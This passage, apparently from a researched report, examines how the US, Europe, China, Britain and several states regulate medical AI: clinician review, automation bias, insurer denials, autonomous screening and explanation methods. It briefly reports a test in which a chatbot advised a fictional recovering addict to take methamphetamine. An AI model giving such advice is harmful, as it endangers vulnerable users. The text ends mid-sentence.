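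An American version of the heart clinic's ranking software could pass the first criterion by using the family doctor's description of a heart tracing instead of the tracing itself. Its use of missed appointments would be harder to justify under the second criterion. The FDA expects well-understood and accepted sources to support the relevance of each piece of information to the patient's care, and a missed appointment is poor evidence about the condition of the heart.

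Congress also let the health secretary withdraw the exemption from a software function by issuing an order finding that the function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The secretary must first give notice and invite comments.

### What the clinician has to be able to see

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

- the intended use, including which professionals should use the software and for which patients;
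- the medical information the software needs, how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good the data must be;
- a plain-language description of how the maker developed and validated the algorithm, covering the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies;
- relevant facts about the individual patient, and a warning if any data are missing, corrupted or unexpected.

These recommendations apply however complex the software is and whether or not its owner keeps it secret, but they don't call for an interpretable model. The FDA lists "AI/ML techniques" among the general methods a maker could name, along with expert panels and statistical modelling, and it doesn't ask for the model's weights. It does think clinicians will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching her test results to a guideline's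 criteria.

A black-box model might therefore qualify. At a public meeting in March 2026, someone asked how the fourth criterion applies to large language models. An official replied that such software may meet the criterion if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis for its recommendations, according to the FDA's transcript, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). The reply restated the criterion, so makers still have to work out how a language model could meet it.

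Two examples in the guidance show how much depends on disclosure. In one, software searches a database of clinical studies and ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a patient. In the other, software does the same with depression treatments. The chemotherapy software is exempt because the doctor can open the full studies, see how strong each one is, and see which best match the patient. The depression software is a device because it doesn't provide the full studies or identify the best matches. The FDA doesn't suggest that either program ranks treatments better.

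### The mammogram software trained on 100,000 cases

The FDA's most instructive example is a program that gives a doctor a list of follow-up options after a woman's annual mammogram. It reads her medical record, including the findings in her latest mammography report. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics and hospitals, and summarises its performance using the cancers that later scans and biopsies detected. The label describes the software's purpose, users, patients and outputs. The doctor doesn't have to decide within minutes, and should have enough time and training to assess the studies.

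The program passes the first three criteria because it reads a report instead of an image and offers a doctor several options. But it fails the fourth for three reasons, so the FDA classifies it as a device. The guidance doesn't include a corrected version, so the right-hand column of this table applies the FDA's general recommendations to the example.

| What the doctor can't find out | What the maker would have to disclose |
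|---|---|
| Which information the software takes from the record and the radiologist's report | A list of the inputs, with where each comes from, why it is relevant and how complete it must be |
| Whether the maker developed and validated the algorithm on separate sets of patients, and who those patients were | How it separated the two sets, the mix of sites, breast density and ethnicity in each, and any groups in which accuracy was poor or untested |
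| Which variables most influenced the recommendations | The main facts behind this woman's list of options, and any data that were missing |

The second row matters because a maker that tested the program on some of its training cases would overstate the program's accuracy. And if 90,000 of the 100,000 cases came from one city hospital that saw few women with dense breasts, a doctor whose patient has dense breasts should know that before trusting the list.

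The first two disclosures can go in a leaflet, since they are the same for every patient. The third has to appear on the screen and change with each woman. It might read:

*Consider an additional ultrasound. Main reasons: very dense breast tissue in the report of 3 March; mother had breast cancer at 44. Genetic test result: not found in the record.*

With the program's reasons in view, the doctor could notice that the patient's aunt, not her mother, had the cancer, or that the genetic test result arrived yesterday. If the program is a neural network, the reasons have to come from a post-hoc explanation. The guidance does not include a test of whether such an explanation is faithful, whereas the EU's Court of Justice requires an account of the principles "actually applied".

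The maker could disclose all three things without changing any of the program's recommendations. It could also withhold the information, accept that the program is a device, and go through FDA review.

### Why no explanation exempts a sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can kill a patient within hours. The FDA considers software that searches patients' records for signs of sepsis and alerts a nurse to be a medical device, even if the maker adds explanations.

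The agency argues that urgency worsens automation bias because people don't have time to consider other information. The fourth criterion requires an independent review, which a clinician without time can't carry out. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore fails this criterion, even if it displays all its reasons.

Even reasons that take only seconds to check help only when the alarm goes off. If the alarm displays a temperature of 39.4°C, a pulse of 128 and falling blood pressure, a nurse can confirm all three on the monitor. But when the software misses a patient, there is no explanation to read, and a nurse who has come to depend on the alarm may not look. If staff will act on an alarm without a proper check, and relax when it is silent, it makes sense for somebody to test the alarm before the hospital buys it.

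The law firm Cooley raises a different objection in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*. It says that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work, and that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias by citing only a 2004 article from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. That is thin support for a rule that covers every emergency department in the country. But the FDA's claim is stronger than its citation, because researchers have also studied automation bias in medicine, as a later section describes.

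The statute mentions neither urgency nor automation bias, but in 2022 the FDA read both into the third criterion, as Crowell & Moring's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) describes. Some critics also objected that Congress had set no such condition. In 2026 the agency moved the argument to the fourth criterion, which fits it better because reviewing something takes time. The move makes little practical difference because urgent software was already a device under the old reading, as Gonzalez and Newberger point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026).

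It is still unclear how urgent a decision has to be for the software supporting it to be regulated. Software that predicts someone's future risk of a heart attack or similar event can be exempt, but software that predicts that risk for the next 24 hours can't. At the March meeting, the FDA official said that the 24-hour program leaves doctors too little time, but that other software predicting harm within 24 hours wouldn't necessarily be regulated. Software used in intensive care isn't automatically a device, and some alerts are exempt, such as a warning that a patient is allergic to a drug. Makers have to estimate how much time a doctor would have to think, with the examples as their main guide.

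### What changed in 2026

Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said the revision would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The agency issued it without asking for public comments first. The four criteria stayed the same because they are in the statute. The law firm Covington doesn't consider the new guidance a fundamental shift towards deregulation.

The largest change concerns software that gives a single answer. Under the 2022 guidance, software had to offer a list of options to meet the third criterion, partly because the statute refers to "recommendations" in the plural. According to Covington, developers seemed to need a list even when only one option made clinical sense. The FDA also treated any risk score for a specific disease as a diagnostic output, which made the software a device.

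The FDA still holds that a specific output or directive fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules, a policy it calls enforcement discretion. Its examples include software that recommends a particular antibiotic, estimates the risk of dying within 90 days of a lung transplant, or sends a patient with chronic back pain either to a surgeon or to non-surgical care. The back pain software would be a device if it dealt with acute pain after an accident.

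Enforcement discretion is less secure than an exemption because, as Gonzalez and Newberger note, the FDA can withdraw it if necessary, whereas only Congress can change the statute. The agency also hasn't defined "clinically appropriate". Doctors can often choose among several antibiotics for the same infection, and a software maker that wants to display only one has an interest in deciding that the others are inappropriate.

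The second change concerns how much to disclose. Gonzalez and Newberger thought the 2022 recommendations were virtually impossible to follow. The new version keeps most of them, but the level of detail should now suit the user and avoid information overload. This is sensible, because a doctor with ten minutes won't read a forty-page validation report, but it also benefits companies that would rather not disclose much.

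Together, the two changes make the fourth criterion more important. A list of options gives a doctor some reason to compare them, and in 2022 the FDA worried that more specific outputs would encourage automation bias. A doctor who sees only one answer depends more on the explanation, which the agency now allows to be shorter.

Covington notes that the FDA also left unclear how a maker should treat proprietary algorithms or new kinds of evidence that doctors don't yet widely accept. The commissioner presented the revised guidance as part of his AI policy, but it barely discusses AI beyond naming it as a possible method.

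### What the FDA asks once software is a device

The U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use* sets a different standard for devices, "reasonable assurance of the safety and effectiveness of the device". The law divides devices into three classes. Devices in the lowest class need only general controls, while those in the highest normally need full approval before sale. Many in the middle class enter the market through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

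The maker has to document its work. The FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) describes the records that reviewers generally need, most of which companies already produce while developing and testing software. In January 2025, the agency published draft guidance specifically for AI, which Morrison Foerster (2025) summarises as covering the design, development, deployment and maintenance of AI devices as well as the contents of an application. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the FDA wants developers to explain the model's architecture transparently, validate the model in representative populations, consider bias early, and monitor the device after sale in case its performance drifts. The guidance is still a draft, and the FDA has put the final version on the lower-priority half of its agenda.

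None of this creates a general duty to explain individual outputs. A reviewer might learn from a transparent account of the architecture that the mammogram program is a neural network with 40 layers, trained in a certain way, but the doctor would still not know why it suggested an ultrasound for a particular patient. Reviewers may decide that a product isn't safe unless its users receive certain information, and the FDA and its foreign counterparts encourage makers to describe the logic "when available". But a black box with good test results can reach the market. Review of the product then replaces a clinician's review of its reasons. Some devices, which the next section covers, work without a clinician checking each case.

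American law thus partly accommodates both Rudin and London. Makers can get an exemption by letting doctors check the software's reasons, as Rudin would prefer, or they can keep a black box and prove that it works, as London would. But London wanted trials that measure results for patients, and a company can often get through 510(k) with much less evidence.

The FDA may rely even more on testing for generative AI, which produces text or images. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper to gather views on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the paper's two-axis framework as covering how independently a device acts and how consequential an incorrect output would be. AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*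 reports that evaluation before sale would assess a product's competence, first with benchmarks and then with clinical confirmation. A product could presumably pass this evaluation without anyone understanding how it reached its answers.

These ideas are at an early stage. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) stresses that the paper changes no policy and doesn't address whether the FDA has the legal power to do what it discusses. By November the agency had received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, so how strictly to test such devices is still undecided.

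### Does the exemption reward explanations that only look checkable?

Under the fourth criterion, a company can avoid FDA review by explaining its software's recommendations. DocNotes' *Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a blog post about the new guidance, agrees that clinicians should understand a recommendation. But it objects that sophisticated software can now operate without oversight if it avoids urgent decisions and "explains itself well enough". It argues that the quality of explanations will vary and that automation bias is real.

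Suppose the maker of the mammogram software adds a second program that lists dense tissue and family history as the main reasons for an ultrasound. But the neural network relied mostly on which clinic had sent the report, because the clinics in its training data treated different kinds of patients. The listed reasons are sensible, so the doctor agrees with the recommendation. The software now appears to meet the fourth criterion, and its maker can sell it without submitting any evidence to the FDA. The patient may be worse off with the explanation, because without it the FDA could have required that evidence.

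The maker is also the first to judge whether its own software is exempt. Companies can ask the FDA for its view, but the March presentation described this as an option to consider. Gonzalez and Newberger, who think the agency has sometimes been too strict with low-risk software, still ask whether it has put innovation ahead of patient safety. They worry about risk scores and likely diagnoses that nobody has properly validated.

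The FDA would answer that Congress wrote the exemption, and that the agency can't require approval for software Congress has said is not a device. The agency also asks makers in its guidance for much more than a plausible reason on a screen. A maker who followed the guidance would disclose the validation results, the patients in the data and any gaps in the record. A doctor who saw that the software had never been tested on patients like hers could then decide to ignore it. The agency warns that some developers may need usability tests to check whether clinicians can review the recommendations. At the March meeting, the official said it may ask for information about those tests if a product's status is in doubt.

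This defence of the exemption is reasonable for simple software. A program that warns about drug interactions and links to the official label is easy to check, and reviewing every such program would take time the FDA could spend on sepsis alarms. The defence is much weaker for a complex model with a post-hoc explanation, because the doctor can check whether the stated reasons make medical sense but not whether they drove the output. The FDA official also said the agency has no specific recommendations on what a usability test should measure. In such a test, a maker could plant wrong recommendations, as the heart clinic could with its rankings, and choose errors that the explanation should reveal.

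Even a good test wouldn't cover how hospitals use the software after they buy it, because the fourth criterion depends on what the software is intended to do. Europe's data protection law depends instead on what the clinician does. If a supplier designs its ranking software for careful review and a hospital gives the cardiologist 17 seconds per patient, the software probably stays exempt. The supplier would find it harder to claim the exemption if it had advertised that one cardiologist could clear 210 referrals in an hour.

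## Which medical decisions must a human make, and where may a machine act alone?

The FDA's exemption depends on whether a clinician could check a recommendation, but nobody has to check it. Some laws on psychotherapy, prescriptions, and insurers' refusals to pay for care specify who must make the decision. But regulators have allowed software to examine eyes and report chest X-rays as normal without a doctor, and Utah is testing whether software can renew prescriptions.

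### Refusing to pay for care

American health insurers often check whether a treatment is medically necessary before they pay for it, a process called utilization review. In March 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of accepted tests and treatments, and the doctors signed off on denying the mismatched claims in batches. Cigna said the system sped up payment for routine procedures and didn't stop anyone from getting care, because the reviews took place after treatment.

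Reports like this one prompted California to enact SB 1120 in September 2024. Under the Act, software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may decide that a treatment isn't necessary, and that person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history. According to DLA Piper's *California implements new AI and software regulations for insurers* (2024), the Act covers reviews before, during and after treatment, so Cigna's defence wouldn't help an insurer in California.

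Software may still collect the records, compare them with guidelines and draft a recommendation, as long as it doesn't rely only on data about groups of patients. It can probably also approve requests by itself, since California's older rules, to which the Act refers, reserve only refusals and changes for clinicians. An insurer can't avoid the rules by arguing that its program is too simple to be AI. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) treats AI, algorithms and other software alike as "decision support tools".

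To prove a breach, the state needs evidence of what the reviewer did. Insurers must give reasons for a refusal, tell the treating doctor which professional was responsible, and open their software to inspection. If the logs show that the named professional had the file open for 1.2 seconds, the insurer can hardly claim that this person considered the patient's history. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) states that a wilful violation by a health plan is a crime. But the Act sets no minimum review time, so an insurer whose doctors spend two minutes on a software-written summary would be much harder to catch, especially if the summary left out the fact that mattered.

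SB 1120 mostly doesn't protect Californians in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose over the government's own insurance, because federal law governs those plans. The best-known dispute about them involves nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or similar facility after leaving hospital. Families sued UnitedHealth in 2023, alleging that it used these estimates to cut off payment against doctors' advice. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions, and a judge allowed part of the case to continue in 2025. A Senate subcommittee found that the company's refusal rate for this type of post-hospital care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, though this doesn't prove that the software caused the rise.

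Federal rules that took effect for 2024 require each plan to base its decision on the individual patient's history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. Before a plan refuses care as unnecessary, a physician or other professional with suitable expertise must review the case. The agency that runs Medicare explained in February 2024 that a plan may use software to predict how long someone will need care, but may not stop paying because of that prediction alone. If software predicts 17 days of care and the patient still can't climb stairs on day 17, the plan must take that into account when deciding whether to keep paying.

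Patients can expose a breach by appealing. A different physician must reconsider a refusal based on medical necessity, and if the plan still refuses, the case goes automatically to an outside reviewer. The health research organisation KFF found that people appealed about 12% of the plans' refusals of advance approval in 2023, and the plans at least partly reversed about 82% of those. This suggests that many patients accept refusals they could have overturned, and a system that relies on appeals won't find those refusals. The 82% figure may not hold for all refusals, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

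### Psychotherapy in Illinois and prescriptions in China

Illinois banned AI therapists in August 2025. State officials cited a test in which a chatbot advised a fictional recovering addict to take a little methamphetamine to get through the week. Psychologists had also warned that some chatbots posed as licensed therapists. Under the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, only a licensed professional may provide therapy to the public. The therapist may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling, and may use it to record or transcribe sessions if the client consents in writing. AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it.

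But AI may not communicate with clients therapeutically or detect their emotions, even under supervision. These bans are easier to enforce than a duty to review, because an inspector can test an advertised AI therapist by using it, without having to determine how carefully someone read a treatment plan. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

The definition of therapy causes more difficulty. The Act exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy, so a company might sell much the same chatbot as a "wellness companion". The Act also may not protect someone who regularly talks to a general-purpose chatbot about wanting to die, although the danger is at least as great as with a chatbot sold as therapy.

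In China, some internet pharmacies let customers choose a drug and then supplied a prescription within seconds, which made the doctor's check almost meaningless. The National Health Commission's 2022 rules on internet diagnosis and treatment require the doctor who sees the patient to write the prescription personally. They forbid using AI to generate prescriptions automatically or to impersonate or replace the doctor in the consultation. Doctors must also verify their identity before they see patients online.

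The Chinese rules also require clinics to store the conversation, any audio or video, and the prescription for at least three years, and to give provincial regulators access to their data. An inspector could then look for prescriptions issued before any real conversation, or for a doctor who saw 90 patients in an hour. The rules are less clear about a program that proposes a drug and dose for the doctor to confirm. This looks like ordinary decision support if the doctor has talked to the patient and changes the dose when necessary, but it is effectively automatic prescribing if the doctor confirms every proposal.

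| Rule | Who must decide | What software may still do | Likely evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1120 | A competent licensed clinician, for refusals and changes | Sort, compare, recommend and probably approve | Review times, audits, the named reviewer's account |
| Medicare Advantage | A professional with suitable expertise, before a refusal | Predict and recommend, using the patient's own facts | Appeals, audits, refusals that match the prediction |
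| Illinois, psychotherapy | A licensed therapist | Administration, transcripts with consent, drafts for approval | The app itself, its advertising, clients' complaints |
| China, online prescriptions | The doctor who saw the patient | Support the doctor without replacing them | Stored conversations and times of prescriptions |

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is much less specific and doesn't reserve any medical decision for a doctor. It classifies AI used in healthcare as "high-impact" if it could significantly affect someone's life, safety or basic rights. Businesses that develop such AI or offer services based on it must manage its risks, arrange human supervision and, as far as technically feasible, be able to explain its results and the main criteria behind them. A hospital that only uses another company's device may have few duties under the Act.

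### An eye examination without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and cause blindness. Treatment works best before the patient notices symptoms, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations. Many in the United States don't get them. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to check people with diabetes for this damage in ordinary doctors' offices. It was the first medical AI system the agency allowed to give a diagnostic result without a specialist interpreting the images.

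A member of staff photographs both eyes. The software then reports either that the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or that the result is negative and the patient should return in 12 months. If the photographs aren't good enough, it gives no diagnosis.

Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company behind the system, published the trial with colleagues in 2018. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at 10 primary care sites. The staff who took the photographs had no experience of eye imaging and received four hours of training. An independent reading centre judged each patient's condition from more detailed images, which the software did not receive. The researchers had set the standards for success in advance.

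The analysis included 819 patients. Of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy, the software detected 173, a sensitivity of 87.4%. Of the 621 who didn't, it correctly cleared 556, a specificity of 89.5%. After adjusting for how they had recruited patients, the researchers reported a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, against minimum targets of 85% and 82.5%.

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. At the unadjusted rates, the software would miss about 13 of them and refer about 95 people who don't have the disease. If the errors were independent, another screening a year later might catch most of the 13, but the software may miss the same patient again if their eye disease has an unusual appearance. The system is useful mainly because many of the 100 wouldn't otherwise have had an examination.

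The authorisation covers only adults aged 22 or older who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and the system originally worked with only one model of camera. Doctors shouldn't use it on people with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, or on people who have had certain eye treatments. It doesn't test for glaucoma or other eye diseases, so a negative result doesn't mean that the eyes are healthy.

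The company, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the system's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance. American Medical Association policy recommends this for developers of autonomous AI, since they are best placed to manage the system's own errors. The doctor who orders the test still has some responsibility. If the software refers a patient and the office loses the referral, or if staff test someone with blurred vision, the office may well be at fault. But the doctor doesn't have to answer for a reading of the retina that they couldn't have checked, which avoids the moral crumple zone that Elish described.

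### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which writes final reports on chest X-rays that it classifies as normal and sends the rest to a radiologist. ChestLink is certified as a class IIb device, so a notified body had to assess it.

In 2023, a Danish team led by Louis Plesner tested software meant to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, using stored images from 1,529 hospital patients. Experienced radiologists had judged 1,100 of the images abnormal and 429 normal. The software flagged 1,090 of the abnormal ones, a sensitivity of 99.1%. To reach that sensitivity, it had to flag many normal images too, and it cleared only 120 of the 429. Autonomous reporting would therefore have spared radiologists from reading about 8% of the X-rays.

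Despite the 99.1%, about 1 in 13 of the images that the software would have reported as normal were abnormal (10 of 130), and one of those 10 showed a critical abnormality. The share is high because most of these hospital patients had something wrong with them. If a family doctors' X-ray service had 800 normal images in every 1,000 and the software performed equally well, the software would report about 226 as normal, of which only 2 would be abnormal. The same program could be acceptable in one setting and questionable in another, so a hospital needs to know how common disease is among its own patients before it stops human review.

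Certification also doesn't settle who is responsible for the report. European radiation safety law requires a practitioner to take clinical responsibility for medical X-rays, which includes evaluating the result. A hospital could argue that a radiologist who sets up and monitors the software meets this requirement, but a national authority might insist that a person look at each image.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

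Utah went further in January 2026, when it let the company Doctronic test an AI agent that renews prescriptions. The agent covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company follows a contract that includes safety and privacy protections.

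TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI system in Utah's pilot can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. A licensed professional must already have prescribed the drug. The system checks the patient's identity and looks for reasons not to continue the drug. Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) reports that the trial excludes high-risk drugs and the system passes uncertain cases to clinicians.

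The published results come from a phase when doctors still reviewed the system's work. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. So for every 100 requests, it recommended about six renewals that a doctor disagreed with. Some of these may have been harmless differences of opinion, since doctors don't always agree with each other either, but others may have been mistakes that would have reached patients if the system had acted alone.

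The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the sample was small. The state's AI office has begun an independent review, which should provide stronger evidence, particularly if it records how serious each disagreement was.

*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* describes a plan in which doctors review the output for the first 250 patients. That is enough to catch common errors but not rare ones. If 1.2% of renewals caused serious harm, doctors would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no serious harm among 250 patients (0.988²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). At a 1.2% rate, 10,000 renewals would seriously harm about 120 people. The real rate may be far lower, but reviewing 250 patients can't establish that.

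The information available to the system also matters. A patient may not know that last month's blood test showed failing kidneys, which can make an ordinary dose dangerous. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) examined whether the trial should require access to the patient's health record, and compared the benefits of access with the information clinicians routinely have when they renew prescriptions. The comparison is fair, since an urgent care doctor may not have the record either, but that doctor can notice swollen ankles and call a colleague when something seems wrong.

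The physicians and other clinicians on Utah's Medical Licensing Board say the trial blindsided them, according to Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026). The board wrote to the AI office in April. Leaving the board out was a mistake even if the software turns out to be safe, because its members investigate bad prescribing and know how it usually happens.

### What do the exceptions have in common?

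All three systems seem to do a narrow task, have a measured error rate, refer doubtful cases to a person, and come from a company that can be held responsible. One might conclude that a machine may act alone whenever it meets these conditions.

The eye examination meets the conditions well, and ChestLink meets them fairly well, although the practitioner's legal responsibility complicates the last one. Utah's trial meets them only partly, because the state agreed to it before anyone had measured how the system would perform there. Officials are using the trial to measure the system's error rate, whereas the FDA required that measurement for IDx-DR beforehand. They justify this by having doctors check the early cases, so the trial will become a real exception to human review only when those checks stop.

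The four conditions also don't explain why other decisions are still reserved for people. An insurer could build a program that judges only requests for knee scans, publish its error rate, send difficult cases to a doctor and accept full liability. SB 1120 would still bar the program from refusing a scan. Illinois would also forbid an AI therapist for mild insomnia, no matter how well it tested.

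The distinction between approving and refusing care doesn't explain where machines may act alone either. It fits the rules in California, where software can probably approve care but can't refuse it, and in Utah, where software can renew a drug but doubtful cases go to a clinician. But ChestLink acts alone only when it finds nothing wrong, and after a negative result from the eye examination, the patient is sent away for a year. If that result is wrong, the patient loses care, just as they would if an insurer wrongly refused it.

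Three other differences explain the rules better. One is whether anyone can establish the right answer. A reading centre can determine whether a retina is damaged, so researchers can count the software's mistakes. Whether a ninth week in a nursing home is "medically necessary" depends partly on what a society is willing to pay for, so no laboratory can determine it. An error rate for such decisions would mostly measure how often the software agreed with the person checking it.

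Financial incentives also matter. An insurer saves money when its software refuses care, and an online pharmacy earns money when its software prescribes. An American clinic receives the same payment for an AI eye examination whether the result is positive or negative. A license doesn't make a doctor impartial, as the Cigna doctors showed, but a licensed doctor has professional duties and a career to lose. Utah is the awkward case because a company that sells renewals has some commercial reason to grant them, which makes the independent review more important.

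The last difference is what patients would get without the machine. For many people with diabetes, the alternative was no eye examination. Supporters of the Utah trial make a similar argument about patients who run out of pills because they can't get an appointment. The argument is good for blood pressure tablets, because a gap in treatment is dangerous, but weaker for hospital X-rays, which a radiologist would normally read anyway, if more slowly.

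Illinois and Utah regulate medical AI differently partly because Illinois legislators were more worried about bad chatbots, while Utah's were more worried about a shortage of doctors. Illinois could have allowed AI therapy for people on long waiting lists, but its legislators chose to ban it after some alarming examples.

If a lawmaker applied California's approach to the heart clinic, software could move patients up the waiting list, but only a cardiologist could move anyone down. This rule would make sense only if the clinic had spare appointments for the patients the software rated urgent. On a fixed list, if the software moves 30 people ahead of a woman in 157th place, she drops to 187th without anyone having decided to move her down.

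### Britain's plan for staged authorisation

Britain's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare proposed a more general way to decide how independently a system should operate. Its 44 recommendations of September 2026 include "staged authorisation", under which a new model would start with close supervision and tight limits, and would get fuller authorisation once real use had shown it to be safe. *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* compares this to L-plates, the signs that learner drivers display on British cars.

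This resembles the Utah trial, but the Commission would connect it to the device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), and to hospitals that can show they are ready. It suits software whose performance depends on local patients, as with the chest X-rays. The hard part will be deciding when a system passes. Regulators would need to set the number of cases and the acceptable error rate in advance, as the IDx-DR researchers did. Otherwise, a hospital that had come to depend on the software would find it hard to accept that the software had failed.

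The Commission also wants continuous monitoring after authorisation. One recommendation, quoted in Robinson's *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare* (2026), would let regulators identify which version of a device is in use. Otherwise, if the January version of a program harmed a patient, an investigator might test the March version by mistake. Manufacturers would report falling performance and could face fines for breaking the rules, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The public would be able to look up safety information about particular devices.

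The Commission recommends a "proportionate, system-level approach" to telling patients about the use of AI in their care. This could mean a poster in the waiting room for software that sharpens images, and a personal notice for software that helps decide on surgery. The wording leaves health authorities to decide what kind of notice each use needs, so patients can't yet count on the kind that French law requires.

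In its foreword, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) acknowledges that the public wants human oversight and describes the challenge as finding a way for AI and humans each to do what they are good at. HTN reported in June that people who gave evidence had also asked for explainability. The recommendations HTN later described include better transparency for device users, but none reserves a type of decision for a doctor or gives patients a right to an explanation of an individual output. The Commission relies more on supervision, monitoring and clear responsibilities. It also recommends that the MHRA give manufacturers guidance on human factors, meaning how people actually work with a device. HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, welcomed that recommendation in *Our response to the National Commission recommendations*.

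This choice is defensible, since a rule that named particular decisions might soon be out of date. Members of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare wanted regulation to prepare now for systems as capable as human health professionals in many areas, according to the *National AI Commission 3rd meeting public minutes*. But *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from ai@cam at the University of Cambridge, warns that flexible oversight can come to exist in name only, and suggests protecting human judgement with evidence requirements and limits on what AI may do.

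The Commission wants contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers to specify who controls which risks, so that responsibility doesn't fall on frontline staff. It also wants the government to ensure that patients can get redress when their care falls below a reasonable standard. Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, welcomed the Commission's recognition of the "liability sink" problem. But in Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*, Medical Protection's deputy medical director regretted the lack of specific recommendations on product liability law. This gap matters because a contract can divide the costs between a hospital and its supplier, but an injured patient isn't a party to it and may still find it easiest to sue over the doctor's decision.

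The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) confirms that the government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026. Acceptance doesn't itself change the law. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that the MHRA promised draft guidance by December on managing changes to AI devices, and a consultation in 2027 on how to classify them. Many manufacturers currently declare their own software to be class I, the lowest risk, and the Commission thinks some of these products need more scrutiny before use. The government has so far committed only to exploring staged authorisation.

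## How are explanations of a medical model produced, and can they be trusted?

Laws that require an explanation of medical software mostly let the maker decide how to produce it. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, points out that regulators ask for meaningful information about a system's logic but not for a particular method. Different methods can give different reasons for the same output.

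Suppose an emergency department has software that estimates the risk that a patient will need intensive care within a day. Its only inputs are whether the patient has a fever and whether their blood pressure is low. The estimate is 10% with neither sign, 20% with fever only, 30% with low blood pressure only, and 60% with both. A man arrives with both signs, and the doctor wants to know why his estimate is 60%.

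### Interpretable models

The doctor could read this whole model off a card with four numbers. That is the same as running the model, so the card can't misrepresent how the model works.

With 20 yes-or-no facts, the card would need more than a million numbers, so designers often make a points score instead. They fit a regression to data from past patients, which gives each fact a weight, then convert the weights into small whole numbers that people can add up by hand. According to *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026), this conversion loses information and makes the predictions less accurate. Any wrong assumption in the regression also carries over to the score.

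Logistic regression relies on the assumption, which can be wrong, that the effects of different signs add up on the scale of log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A patient with neither sign starts at −2.20, fever adds 0.81 and low blood pressure adds 1.35. The total for both signs is −0.04, which is a risk of 49% instead of 60%. A designer who notices that the combination matters can fix this with an extra weight for patients who have both signs, much as Caruana and colleagues included ten pairs of factors in their pneumonia model.

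Simple models can still be accurate. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) cites a stroke prediction model that matched the most accurate algorithms and was as easy to read as an ordinary clinical score. But a readable model can still be wrong, as the asthma rule was, and its weights don't necessarily reflect causes.

### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

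When a model is too complex to read, a program can run it many times to work out how much each input contributed to one output, which is called feature attribution. The best-known method comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide winnings fairly among players who had cooperated. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapted it into SHAP, which is now widely used in medicine.

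The contribution of input *j* is

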